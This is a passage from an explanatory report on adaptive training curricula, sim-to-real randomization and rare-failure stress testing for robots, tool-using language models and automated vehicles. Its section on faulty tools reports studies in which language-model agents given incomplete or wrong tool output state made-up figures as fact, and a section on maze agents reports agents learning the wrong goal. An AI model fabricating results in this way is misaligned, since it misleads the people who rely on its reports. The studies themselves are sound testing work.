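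An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose success scores 1 and failure scores 0. If the agent has never solved a solvable level, its true regret there is 1, but MaxMC is about 0 because the agent's highest score so far is 0 and it expects to fail. On a level the agent always solves, its true regret is 0. But if it sees too little of that level to be confident and predicts a score of 0.7, MaxMC is 0.3, so the mastered level gets the higher priority. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that poor value estimates like this are the cause, because the JaxNav robot sees very little of its surroundings.

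The correlation with success was slight and came from a single trained agent, so it is weak evidence by itself. A second experiment makes the diagnosis more convincing. The researchers replaced the estimate with the agent's failure rate on levels they knew to be solvable, which is close to its true regret. This version performed about as well as the best method in the study, so choosing levels by regret worked when the regret was accurate. Using the failure rate worked badly once the researchers included impossible levels, because the agent always fails them.

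Bad estimates hurt performance in practice. In a version of JaxNav with four robots, each heading for its own goal, the established regret-based methods, which score and store levels, did no better than domain randomization, which draws levels at random.

### Learnability

Rutherford and colleagues propose *learnability* as an alternative to estimating regret. If an agent solves a level with probability p, the level's learnability is p × (1 − p). The first factor is the chance that an attempt succeeds and so gives the agent something to learn from. The second is how much the agent could still improve. The table compares learnability with true regret when success scores 1 and failure scores 0.

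| Level | Success rate p | True regret | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvable, never solved so far | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Solved occasionally | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Solved half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Solved usually | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Mastered | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Their training method, Sampling for Learnability (SFL), uses this score to choose levels. With its default settings, the current agent attempts 5,000 random levels, and the program keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability. The agent then trains for 50 rounds on an equal mixture of these and new random levels before the program repeats the selection. SFL performed best in all four worlds that Rutherford and colleagues tested, including the one with four robots, although in an ordinary maze world its lead appeared only on the hardest levels. Other papers have since used the score, including *Dreaming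 in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026).

SFL needs tasks with a clear success or failure, and a simulator fast enough to run thousands of attempts that aren't used for training. A bigger concern for rare emergencies, shown in the first row of the table, is that a solvable emergency that always ends in a crash gets the same score as an impossible one. It won't enter the store until the agent first succeeds at it, either after practice on something easier or by luck. An adversary with access to the true regret would choose that emergency immediately.

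### The worst of 10,000 levels

Rutherford and colleagues also criticised the standard test for these agents, a set of hand-designed levels like the mazes in the PAIRED experiment. They argued that such levels are arbitrary, so success on them may not represent an agent's general ability. The levels also do not test the main promise of regret-based training, that the agent will cope with the worst solvable level.

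Their own test measures *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average performance on the worst given percentage of scenarios. It has four steps:

1. Draw 10,000 random levels that have a solution.
2. Let the agent attempt each one ten times.
3. Select the levels on which it did worst, for example the worst 1%, which is 100 levels.
4. Let it attempt those levels again, and report its average success in these new attempts.

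The new attempts are necessary because bad luck makes some levels look harder than they are. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has a 50% chance of passing each of 2,000 levels. If it attempts every level four times, its success rate on the quarter where it did worst is 19%. On new attempts at those same levels, it would succeed about 50% of the time.

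The test showed differences that the usual measures had not. With one robot in JaxNav, all methods had similar average success over the random levels, but SFL did better than the others on the worst levels. In the ordinary maze world, most methods were about equal on the hand-designed levels, and SFL was again better on the worst random levels.

CVaR cannot replace hand-designed levels, though, because it covers only the levels that the random generator produces. If 1 random level in 10,000 contains a particular hazard, a sample of 10,000 may well not include it. If one level in the sample does contain the hazard, that level is at most one of the 100 in the worst 1%, so it hardly affects the result. Random blocks practically never form a labyrinth, so CVaR would probably not have shown that the randomly trained agents of 2020 could not get through one. A person can draw a labyrinth on purpose,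 just as the LADEE simulation supervisor (SimSup) could put an electrical fault into the few minutes when it mattered.

Results on a hand-designed level are therefore good evidence about that kind of level and can reveal a gap in the generator's coverage, but they are poor evidence about how often an agent will fail in general. Reusing the same levels across studies weakens that evidence further. Several studies, including *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, have tested agents on the same eight mazes, so researchers may have settled on methods that suit those mazes, much as pilots prepared for a known examiner.

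Furelos-Blanco and colleagues used both kinds of test. ACCEL usually did better than robust PLR on the worst random problems, but the two ended up about equal on 150 problems that the researchers had designed to require skills such as planning ahead.

### Learning the right goal from a few revealing levels

Neither test shows directly whether an agent has learned to pursue the right goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied this in three maze worlds to see how far their theorems hold in real training. In each world, most training levels were consistent with both the intended goal and a wrong one. The researchers varied the share of revealing levels, where the two goals conflict, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, then tested the agents only on those levels.

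- Cheese in the Corner is the example behind the theorems, in which a mouse may learn to seek the top-left corner instead of the cheese.
- In Cheese on a Dish, the cheese and a dish are nearly always in the same place, so a mouse can do well by going to the dish.
- In Keys and Chests, the mouse opens chests with keys. Most levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so picking up every key is sensible. The revealing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse that gathers every key wastes time.

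Agents trained with domain randomization needed about 10% revealing levels to learn the right behaviour in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests, but 1% was enough in Cheese on a Dish. Below these shares, they still moved competently but pursued the wrong goal. Much longer training on Cheese on a Dish helped only slightly.

The researchers compared this with robust PLR and ACCEL, calculating regret in two ways. The practical way subtracts the agent's current average score from the highest score it has achieved on the level. The exact way uses a program that solves each maze to find the best possible score. In Cheese in the Corner, agents learned the right goal under every combination of method and calculation with 1% revealing levels, and some combinations needed fewer. As the theory predicts, the methods presented the revealing levels much more often than the random generator did.

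Keys and Chests was the only world where domain randomization did better than ACCEL with the practical estimate. A mouse rarely gets a high score by chance when there are only three chests, so its best score so far is often below what is possible. The estimate therefore missed much of the regret on the revealing levels, and ACCEL did not favour them. ACCEL then made matters worse by filling the store with variations on the wrong levels. With exact regret, ACCEL learned the intended goal in all three worlds, even when only 1 random level in 100,000 was revealing.

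That last result is impressive, but a designer could not count on it outside a maze. It depends on calculating the best possible outcome, which a program can do for a route to a piece of cheese but nobody can do for most real emergencies. The practical estimate is the fairer guide to what these methods can do now. It worked in the two simpler worlds and failed in the more complicated one.

The kind of edits allowed also mattered. In the main experiments, ACCEL could not edit an ordinary level into a revealing one, so it depended on the generator to produce the first revealing levels. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed edits that moved the cheese away from the corner, ACCEL could prevent the agent from learning the wrong goal even if the generator never produced a revealing level.

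### Mazes that seldom need the key

*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (January 2026) suggests that learnability is not a general solution to poor regret estimates. The study added a locked door and a key to the standard mazes. In nearly all random mazes, the agent can walk around the door and ignore the key. The few that require the key are the hardest to learn. All the test mazes required it, so agents had to learn from these rare levels.

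PLR did extremely badly here with either of the usual regret estimates, and SFL also did poorly. The study suggests that a success rate may carry too little information in such a world, because it records only whether the agent succeeded, not how close it came.

The study's own estimate, Maximised Negative Advantage, uses the whole attempt. If the agent's value estimate is high at some point, perhaps because it is holding the key beside the door, then a good score was probably within reach. The gap between that estimate and what the agent went on to achieve is a sign of regret. Positive value loss, by contrast, gives a level a high score when the agent does better than expected, which is an odd way to look for difficulty. With the new estimate, PLR became the best of the methods that rely on stored levels. However, a value estimate can be too optimistic, so the program gives a score of zero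 to any level the agent has never solved. As a result, it misses emergencies that always end in failure, as learnability does.

The study also tested a generator that learns, like PAIRED's, but builds the maze while the agent explores, adding only the parts that come into view. It can therefore learn which parts caused trouble, whereas PAIRED's adversary gets one score for an entire maze. In the ordinary mazes, the new generator eventually did about as well as replaying stored levels, and an older type that built each maze in advance did far worse. In the mazes with keys, the new generator was the best method. Its lead grew when the researchers enlarged the grid from 13 squares a side to 17 and 21, because a larger random maze is less likely to require the key.

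Training with the new generator took about four times as long as with PLR or ACCEL. The extra time may be worthwhile when useful scenarios are very rare. But the method relies on knowing which parts of a level the agent can currently see, which is simple to determine on a grid but much harder with a camera or a damaged aircraft.

### How much of the benefit is an easy start?

Most of these comparisons don't show whether methods that adapt to the agent do better because they choose levels well or because they usually start with easier ones. Gilewicz and colleagues tested this in October 2026 on five simulated four-legged robots, comparing 14 training methods on terrain with slopes, stairs, gaps and blocks. They trained each robot five times with each method. The robots could not see the ground, and an attempt succeeded if the robot covered a set distance without falling.

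Two of the methods were controls that drew terrain at random, like domain randomization, but made it easier. One reduced every slope and step to a tenth of its normal size, and the other gave each piece of terrain a random difficulty. Another method used a common robotics rule that starts a group of robots on mild terrain, makes the terrain harder when at least half succeed, and makes it easier when they do not get far. Engineers wrote the rule by hand, but it adapts to the learner, as unsupervised environment design (UED) does.

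The table gives success rates on two of the robots, Go1 and Barkour. "Random" means random terrain at a quarter of full difficulty, and "new" means regular terrain such as staircases and trenches, which no method used in training.

| Training method | Go1, random | Go1, new | Barkour, random | Barkour, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization, full range | 35% | 30% | 21% | 22% |
| Domain randomization, easy terrain | 62% | 39% | 60% | 28% |
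| Hand-written difficulty rule | 62% | 46% | 60% | 43% |
| ACCEL | 54% | 45% | 55% | 38% |
| PLR scored by learnability | 45% | 41% | 31% | 45% |
| PAIRED | 29% | 37% | 23% | 27% |

Making the randomly drawn terrain easier produced almost all of the available improvement. This is partly because the test used quarter-difficulty terrain, which suits agents that practised on mild ground. But ordinary domain randomization also fell short of the best method on every robot at full difficulty, which is exactly what it trains on. A beginner presumably learns little from steep stairs if it falls over whatever it does.

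On the new terrain, the hand-written rule beat easy randomization by 7 percentage points for Go1 and 15 for Barkour. This comparison is more relevant to a designer who cares about conditions absent from training, and it favours methods that raise the difficulty as the agent improves.

Across five robots and four sets of test terrain, the hand-written rule was the best method, or not significantly worse than the best, in 13 of 20 cases. The same was true of ACCEL in 11 cases and of ordinary domain randomization in none. It was true of PAIRED in only one case, on a robot for which all 14 methods had nearly the same low success rate, even though PAIRED used twice as much simulation. But PAIRED had a higher average than ordinary domain randomization on the new terrain for three of the five robots, a weaker version of its result in the mazes.

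These counts are rough, because five runs per method leave a lot of room for chance and Gilewicz and colleagues did not correct for the many comparisons. No method was best everywhere. On three robots, the best method for random terrain was not the best for new terrain, so an engineer who had tested only on random terrain would have picked the wrong method for new terrain.

The 2026 evidence therefore changes the conclusions to draw from the four-robot experiment of 2024. Training on random draws from a wide, difficult range now seems weak, but much of the weakness disappears when the draws are easier. The claim that adaptive selection is better has held up best on unfamiliar terrain and in worlds where useful levels are rare.

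### When the learner is the problem

A poor result can also come from the agent's neural network rather than its levels. In *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula*, Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026) trained agents in Kinetix, a world of varied physics puzzles with movable shapes, joints and thrusters. Agents trained with PLR scored higher than those trained with domain randomization, but in the most complex puzzles PLR kept prioritizing levels that the agent seldom solved and was learning little from.

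This resembles the stalled regret that Beukman and colleagues described, in which an adversary keeps presenting levels on which no further improvement is possible. Obando-Ceron and colleagues looked for another explanation in the network itself. Its weights kept growing during training, and in the most complex puzzles it became worse at predicting which attempts would score well. PLR uses those predictions to choose levels, so a deteriorating network can also lead to worse choices of training levels.

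The researchers then limited the size of the weights and changed how the network learned to predict scores, without altering the rule for choosing levels. Performance improved with PLR, ACCEL, learnability sampling and domain randomization. The researchers cannot say that growing weights caused the original problem, and they tested only one world and one training algorithm. But because performance improved under all four methods, some failures that seem to come from the curriculum may come from the learner.

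When PLR training on the simplest puzzles continued from two billion steps to five billion, the unmodified agents' scores fell, while the stabilized agents' scores kept rising. The result of comparing training methods can therefore depend on when training stops, and extra practice with rare scenarios helps only if the network can still learn from it.

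## Do randomized simulators prepare robots and tool-using language models?

The agents in mazes and on simulated terrain were tested in the same kind of simulator that trained them, but a real robot has to work outside the simulator, where conditions differ. This difference is called the reality gap, and the usual remedy is domain randomization, which varies the simulator from one attempt to the next. If the simulator varies enough, the real world should fall within the range of conditions that the policy can already handle. Most of the evidence concerns ordinary differences, such as a new tablecloth or a heavier object, and much less concerns parts that break.

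### What engineers randomize

*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI's researchers varied many features of the simulation for their robot hand. They changed the scene's appearance, including the lighting, textures and camera positions, and its physics, including friction and the size and mass of the cube. They also varied the delay between a command and the movement, and added two kinds of noise to the simulated sensors, one fixed for the whole attempt and one redrawn at every step. To stand in for physical effects they had not modelled, they added disturbances generated by neural networks with random weights.

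The ranges did not have to be realistic. By the end of training, simulated gravity ranged from 6 to 14 metres per second squared, although the real value is about 9.8. A range this wide forces a policy to infer how objects are behaving instead of relying on one set of physical constants.

When trained without randomization, the network that located the cube in camera images misjudged the cube's orientation by 4 degrees in simulation and 129 degrees on real images. Training with randomization raised the error in simulation to 7 degrees but reduced the error on real images to 8 degrees.

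Díez and Aznar (2026), in *Dual Variational Autoencoders for Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer in Low-Cost Robotic Navigation*, call domain randomization over fixed ranges *static*. They describe it as quick and fairly easy, but say that the resulting policies tend to do worse in the real world than those from adaptive methods. Some adaptive methods search for settings that the current policy finds difficult, and others adjust the simulator using data from the real robot. OpenAI's method, *automatic domain randomization*, widens the ranges as the agent improves:

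1. Start with a single simulator that matches measurements of the real robot.
2. Pick one setting, such as friction, and hold it at the top or bottom of its current range while the other settings vary.
3. Average the agent's performance over a number of these attempts.
4. Move that end of the range outwards if the average is high enough, or inwards if it is too low.
5. Repeat with another randomly chosen setting.

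This method adapts to the learner, so it counts as unsupervised environment design (UED) in the narrow sense. But the program draws each setting independently from its own range, rather than searching for damaging combinations as an adversary would.

In simulation, a policy trained this way learned to turn a block in the hand much faster than policies trained on fixed ranges. Among those policies, the ones with wider ranges learned more slowly. This agrees with the results for the four-legged robots of 2026, which learned badly when they started on terrain of full difficulty.

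### The hand that solved a Rubik's cube

Ordinary software worked out which faces of the cube to turn. The policy had to make the turns with five fingers without dropping the cube. Solving the test scramble took 43 moves, made up of 26 face turns and 17 flips of the whole cube.

The best policy trained for months on part of about 13,000 years of simulated experience. In ten attempts on the real hand, using a cube whose built-in sensors reported the angles of its faces, it averaged 27 moves and finished the whole sequence twice. With cameras alone, it averaged 13 moves and never finished. A policy trained for two weeks on fixed ranges averaged fewer than two moves.

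The best policy in that last comparison had far more training than the other, so the block-turning task offers a fairer comparison. Two policies trained for the same time, one on fixed ranges and one on widening ranges, and each then tried to turn a block to as many as 50 target positions in a row. The fixed-range policy averaged 43 targets in simulation and 3 on the real hand, while the widening-range policy averaged 41 and 13. Each had only ten attempts on the real hand, so the size of the advantage is uncertain, but simulator tests alone would have made the two policies look equally good.

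The researchers also disturbed the real hand while it worked on the cube. They put a rubber glove on it, strapped some of its fingers together, covered it with a blanket, and prodded the cube with a pen and a toy giraffe. Of these, strapping the fingers together comes closest to a hardware fault. The policy had not trained for any of these disturbances but still managed several turns and flips under each one. Akkaya and colleagues did not measure how often it succeeded, so this is evidence that the policy could cope, but not that it would do so reliably.

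The researchers tested broken joints only in simulation, where they could run 10,000 trials. When a randomly chosen joint stopped moving partway through a trial, the policy became much more likely to fail, then gradually improved. It seems to have used its memory of recent events to work out what the hand could no longer do. It never did as well as with an intact hand, and it did worse than in trials where the joint was broken from the start. One possible reason is that its memory had already adapted to a working hand. Designers who want a robot to survive a sudden breakage should therefore test sudden breakages as well as robots that start out broken.

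### Tablecloths, lamps and table heights

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger set of real trials, more than 10,000, for *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*. They tested a *vision-language-action model*, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements, on a two-armed robot. The five tasks included pressing a bell, stacking two bowls and hitting a block with a hammer. For each task, the model learned to copy 100 simulated demonstrations.

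The researchers varied up to five features of those demonstrations. They then tested the model in simulation on variations that were not in its training data, and on the real robot with different tablecloths, lighting, objects, clutter and positions. The table gives average success rates over the five tasks.

| Varied in training | New variations in simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19% | 7% |
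| Clutter on the table | 22% | 8% |
| Lighting | 26% | 13% |
| Background | 27% | 15% |
| Camera position | 33% | 21% |
| Table height | 39% | 27% |
| All five | 53% | 38% |

Changes in geometry helped more than changes in appearance. Jin and colleagues suggest that geometric changes strengthen the link between what the camera shows and how the arm has to move. The averages combine tasks with very different results. With all five features varied, the success rate on the hammer task was 49% in simulation and 11.5% on the real robot.

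How often the features changed also mattered. In the experiments above, each feature stayed the same throughout a demonstration. When the camera position changed at every simulation step, real-world success rose by about 6 percentage points on average. Changing the background at every step gained about the same, and changing the lighting gained less than 1 point. Real backgrounds do not change several times a second, so this is another case where unrealistic practice was useful. The researchers think the constant changes taught the model to attend to the objects that mattered and ignore the background.

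Reinforcement learning had an even larger effect. In a slightly altered version of the model, copying plain demonstrations gave a real-world success rate of 5.6%. Reinforcement learning in a simulator without randomization raised this to 33.4%, and adding randomization raised it to 42.8%. Randomization is therefore only one contributor to successful transfer, and possibly not the largest.

These trials included no equipment failures, such as a jammed gripper or a broken camera. Even the best version failed more than half the time at ordinary tasks, so it would be premature to ask how it handles emergencies.

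### Measure the machine or widen the range?

Randomization partly substitutes for knowledge. An engineer who does not know how heavy a part is can either weigh it or train on a range of weights. In *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, Rizvi and Tomar (2026) compared these approaches on a pendulum that a motor has to swing upright. A second simulator with hidden settings stood in for the real machine. Its pendulum had a mass of 2 and a length of 1.5, while the engineer's initial guess was 1 for both.

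One experiment varied how many trial runs on the "real" pendulum were used to estimate its mass and length, from none to 50, and how widely to randomize around the estimate. Scores were negative, and closer to zero was better. With no measurements, the policy scored −771. Ten trial runs raised this to −344, and 40 more made almost no difference. Once there were any measurements, randomizing made the policy worse. Varying both values by up to half lowered the score by 165 to 198 points.

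Training without measurements on a range wide enough to include the true values did not help either, and the resulting policy scored −749. That single policy had to handle every plausible pendulum and was mediocre on this one, although a policy with memory, like the robot hand's, might have adapted better.

Rizvi and Tomar limit their conclusion because only two numbers were unknown and the equations in the training simulator were exactly right. Real robots have slack joints, delays and contact forces that no choice of mass and length can reproduce. The limitation is more serious for rare faults, which don't show up in measurements of a healthy machine. It makes sense to measure what can be measured and randomize only what remains uncertain, which includes most breakages.

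### Accurate simulators and an unsafe policy

A policy trained on a set of simulators can break a safety limit even when every simulator is close to reality. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) proves this with a small example. The agent must earn as much reward as possible while keeping its average *cost*, a separate score for harm, within a fixed limit.

Suppose a delivery robot can choose between two routes. Either may lead into a crowded corridor, where it makes more deliveries but also bumps into people. The limit allows it to end up there 55% of the time.

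| | Chance of the crowded corridor in every simulator | Real chance |
|---|---|---|
| Route A | 55% | 60% |
| Route B | 50% | 55% |

Training selects route A because it earns more reward and just meets the limit in simulation. In reality, route A breaks the limit, and only route B would have been safe. Randomization cannot help, because every simulator makes route A look safer than it is, and so does any average of them.

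The proof works however small the error is, but a smaller error produces a smaller violation. If the simulators were wrong by a tenth of a percentage point, the robot would exceed its limit by the same amount. The example therefore rules out a guarantee, but it does not show that a tiny simulator error causes a large accident. The danger comes from a policy that uses its whole safety allowance in simulation, leaving no margin for error.

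SPiDR, the method that As and colleagues propose, creates such a margin. At each training step, the program tries the agent's action in several randomized simulators, and the more the results differ, the more it adds to the cost. The agent learns to avoid situations where the simulators give different results, such as a fast turn on a surface with uncertain grip. If the added cost is at least as large as the effect of the worst mismatch with reality, the policy provably stays within the limit on the real machine.

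Calculating that mismatch requires data from the real machine. Without such data, researchers have to estimate the mismatch from how much simulators differ. The estimate is poor when all the simulators have the same error. In the example of the two routes, the simulators give identical chances, so comparing them would not reveal the error.

SPiDR nevertheless worked well in practice. The team tested it on a small remote-controlled race car in five real trials and on a four-legged robot in ten. Policies trained with ordinary domain randomization met the safety limits in simulation but far exceeded them in reality, while SPiDR's policies met them in both. SPiDR's policies also did better at the driving task, because the more aggressive policies from ordinary randomization often overshot the target. In six further tasks that used a second simulator in place of reality, SPiDR always met the limit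 and ordinary randomization never did. One of these tasks included physical effects that the training simulator lacked, so the method can sometimes help with effects that the designers left out.

These tests still involved mismatches in normal operation, with no motor or sensor failures. The limit also applies to the average cost, which a very rare disaster barely changes unless its own cost is enormous.

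### Faulty tools for language models

Tool-using language models also work with systems that can fail. The model writes a request in a fixed format, such as a database search, and another program carries it out and returns the result. In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) treat the difference between tidy practice tasks and unreliable real tools as another gap between simulation and reality.

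The team chose 22 types of fault, each backed by a bug report from real software or by a published study. In one bug report, a user's typing error ended up in the name of a tool and crashed the program. Sixteen types alter the written task, and the other six are runtime errors, such as a timeout or denied access, that occur after the model's first request. Language models wrote the typing errors and rephrasings, and fixed rules produced most of the misleading tools.

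To train a model on these faults, the researchers took an existing reinforcement learning recipe, which rewards the right tool and the right arguments, and replaced its roughly 4,000 clean examples with faulty ones. They drew evenly from the 16 types of altered task, regardless of what the model could already do, so the method is domain randomization over a list that people had scripted. They left out the runtime errors to see whether practice with other faults would help the model handle those too.

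The next table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell below its level on clean tasks for the same small model trained with and without faults.

| Kind of fault | In the faulty training set? | Drop after clean training | Drop after faulty training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors and rephrasing | Yes | 2 | 1 |
| Duplicate or similar tools | Yes | 14 | 15 |
| Misleading tool names and descriptions | Yes | 45 | 33 |
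| Runtime errors | No | 32 | 23 |

Accuracy on clean tasks stayed at about 64%, so a training set made up entirely of faults did not noticeably harm ordinary performance. Surprisingly, the model also improved on errors it had never practised (last row). The researchers think it became more persistent. After training on clean tasks, it failed 808 of about 1,200 tests with a runtime error, and in 380 of these it gave up without making another request. After training on faults, it failed 702 and gave up in 240 of them.

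However, the test favours persistence. Each error affects only the first request, and a model that tries again with the right tool and arguments gets full credit, even if it was first denied access, although many real denials are permanent. The result is good evidence that the model gives up less readily, but weaker evidence that it understands what went wrong.

Training that included the relevant fault also worked better than training on other faults alone. A model trained only on rewording and duplicate tools improved its accuracy with misleading descriptions from 19% to 23%. Accuracy reached 30% when a training set of the same size included misleading descriptions. Similarly, the Delft pilots' varied practice helped them with related faults but not with a false airspeed reading.

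### Errors that look like answers

A timeout at least signals to the agent that something is wrong. Other studies from 2026 have injected faults that return believable but incorrect results, mostly to test agents rather than train them.

Such tests need a good comparison, because a language model may act differently each time even when every tool works. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, found that two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63% of the time. *AgentCheck* (2026) describes a program that changes one tool's response and keeps the others constant, so engineers can trace a change in behaviour to the fault. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) pairs each faulty run with a clean run of the same task. Even then, *SSCBench* (2026) points out, an agent may give the same wrong answer either despite a later tool call that revealed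 the correct value or because it never had a chance to discover that value.

In Kraishan's 1,920 trials, six models recognized a problem 91% of the time when the tool reported an error and 59% of the time when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 27% of trials where the tool had worked, so some of the apparent detections were probably false alarms. Models that reasoned at length before acting noticed slightly fewer faults than their simpler counterparts, and changed their plans more often without recovering more often.

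Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, injected nine types of fault into 2,100 agent runs that used real files and databases. The four agents gave the correct final answer in 19% to 68% of runs, and stated a wrong or unsupported one as fact in 6% to 26%. Incomplete data was the worst fault. Agents made up or misstated the answer in 38% of runs with incomplete data, compared with 15% when the computer refused access to a file. In one run, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 when the correct figure was $48,750. A further experiment kept the timing of the fault the same, changed only what the tool returned, and found a similar result.

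Extra supervision helped least when data was incomplete, which is where agents needed it most. When a second, stronger model checked the agent's figures against the tools' output, false answers fell from 17% to 11% of all runs. In runs with incomplete data, they fell only from 38% to 32%, because the agent's figures matched the rows it had received. Telling the agent never to invent data did not help in those runs.

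Training agents on the errors themselves might help more. Kraishan describes an earlier project, PALADIN, that trained agents on injected execution errors and raised their recovery rate from 24% to 90%. The gain was far larger than the one in *AgentRobustBench* on errors that agents had not trained on, although the two studies used different tasks and measures. To teach agents to catch incomplete data, a designer would presumably have to include it in the training set and reward agents for checking for missing rows as well as for trying again.

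## Searching for rare crashes in automated-driving tests

An automated car can drive for months without meeting the situation in which it would crash. Human drivers on American highways average about 480,000 miles between accidents. According to Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, an automated car might need to drive hundreds of millions of ordinary miles to show that it does as well, and might have to start again with a new version of its software. Regulators and developers therefore choose dangerous situations for tests in advance, and researchers have written programs that search for them.

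### Test catalogues

The search for rare crashes usually starts from records of how people crash. In 2007, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) published a typology that sorts police-reported crashes into 37 types by what the vehicles were doing just beforehand, such as changing lanes or closing in on a stopped car. To turn a type into a test, an engineer still has to choose the speeds, the distances and the moment when the other car moves, so each type can produce thousands of scenarios.

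United Nations Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers cars that keep their own lane on motorways. Its guidance on critical traffic focuses on three events: another car cuts in, the car ahead swerves aside and reveals an obstacle, or the car ahead brakes hard. To separate avoidable collisions from unavoidable ones, the guidance uses a simulated attentive driver in the same event. This driver takes 0.75 seconds to start braking after recognising the danger, and the automated car should avoid any collision that the driver avoids.

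Developers also use local crash records. In 2021, Scanlon and colleagues at the robotaxi company Waymo published simulations of 72 fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with Waymo's software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

Lists like these cover human mistakes well, such as speeding or looking away, but they leave out mistakes that people almost never make, and automated cars make some of those. Developers can also tune a car to a fixed list. Pass rates also don't measure how often a car will crash. In one trial, the open-source driving system Autoware.Universe passed 6 of 14 scripted scenarios. Its engineers can work on the eight it failed, but they can't work out from the result how many crashes to expect per million miles.

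Safety also limits what can be tested with real vehicles. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) explains that developers fly only a few scripted encounters, chosen so that the aircraft stay safely apart. The near-collisions that matter most therefore have to be simulated.

### The likeliest path to a near-collision

Lee and colleagues used adaptive stress testing to search automatically for near-collisions involving prototypes of ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. In a near-collision, two aircraft pass within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. ACAS X tells pilots to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed, typically 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision.

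The simulated pilots obeyed the system's instructions after a delay of a few seconds. Otherwise they manoeuvred at random, with probabilities based on radar recordings of American air traffic. The search took control of this randomness:

1. Start with two aircraft in positions that could plausibly lead to a near-collision.
2. At each step, choose how the pilots manoeuvre, and add the logarithm of that choice's probability to the score.
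3. At the end, add a bonus if there was a near-collision. If there wasn't, subtract the distance by which the aircraft missed each other.
4. Repeat thousands of times, returning more often to choices that led to high scores.

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the score favours likely chains of events. A chain of three manoeuvres that each have a 1 in 10 chance has a probability of 1 in 1,000, so it would score higher than a single violent swerve with a probability of 1 in a million. The miss distance shows whether the search is getting closer to a failure before it has found one.

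The search program chose only the *seeds*, the numbers that start a computer's random number generator, and did not need access to the inner workings of the collision-avoidance software. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) explains that this avoids having to control every part of a complicated simulator explicitly. The same seeds always produce the same events, so the program can replay a promising beginning and vary what follows.

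Lee and colleagues searched 100 two-aircraft encounters and found near-collisions in 18. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, plain random sampling found none. The search steered the pilots towards near-collisions, so the 18% is not a failure rate. In almost six million ordinary simulated encounters, a later prototype of the collision-avoidance system had about 1.7 near-collisions per 10,000, 20% fewer than TCAS, the system it was due to replace.

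Some of the discoveries were useful. The search found cases with three aircraft in which all three received instructions to climb at the same rate, and so gained no vertical separation. This happened because the aircraft coordinated only in pairs. The search thus confirmed a weakness that the developers already knew about and were working on.

Many other discoveries were of little practical use. In some, a pilot flying level suddenly accelerated towards an aircraft that was about to pass above or below, leaving no time for any system to help. Lee and colleagues judged such events even rarer than their model implied, because the simulator left out the early traffic alerts that warn real pilots about nearby aircraft. The failures described as most likely are therefore most likely according to the model, and not necessarily in reality. A search that finds no failures doesn't prove there are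 none, because the program may have missed them.

A second version of the method deals with hopeless encounters more directly, by running two systems side by side and looking for events in which only one fails. From 2,700 starting positions, it found near-collisions for ACAS X alone in 10 cases and for TCAS alone in 22. Each of these failures was avoidable, at least in the simulator, because the other system avoided it. PAIRED's second learner serves the same purpose in training.

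### Traffic that turns dangerous at chosen moments

Adaptive stress testing finds ways to fail but does not estimate how often a car will crash. Feng and colleagues designed their 2021 method to do both. They began with recordings of drivers in Michigan and calculated how often people braked, accelerated or changed lanes in each situation on a highway. Simulated cars then chose among 33 manoeuvres at those natural frequencies. Once per simulated second, a program decided whether to interfere:

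1. For every nearby car and every manoeuvre open to it, multiply the natural probability of the manoeuvre by the estimated chance that it would lead to a crash with the tested car.
2. Select the car with the highest total. If no manoeuvre is dangerous, leave all the cars alone.
3. Draw the selected car's manoeuvre from a mixture of the natural frequencies and the products from step 1. The mixture favours manoeuvres that are both dangerous and reasonably common.
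4. Record how much more or less likely the mixture made that manoeuvre than it would be in natural traffic.

The program changed fewer than 2% of the manoeuvres around the tested car. This was enough because most serious crashes depend on what one or two vehicles do over a few seconds.

An invented example shows how to recover the natural crash rate from the recorded probabilities. Suppose a driver in the next lane cuts in sharply on 1 pass in 10,000, and the tested car crashes in a fifth of these cut-ins and never otherwise. The natural crash rate is then 1 in 50,000 passes. In the test, the driver cuts in on half of all passes, so 1,000 passes include 500 cut-ins and 100 crashes. Importance weighting counts each crash as 0.0001 ÷ 0.5, or 0.0002 of a crash. The 100 crashes add up to 0.02, and dividing by 1,000 passes gives 1 in 50,000. In natural traffic, 1,000 passes would have a 98% chance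 of producing no crash.

The method cannot correct a wrong estimate of how often drivers cut in. If drivers in the example really cut in on 1 pass in 1,000, the true crash rate is ten times higher, and no amount of testing with the wrong frequency would reveal it. The accuracy of the result therefore depends as much on the recordings as on the algorithm, and the highway data in the 2021 study came only from dry roads in daylight.

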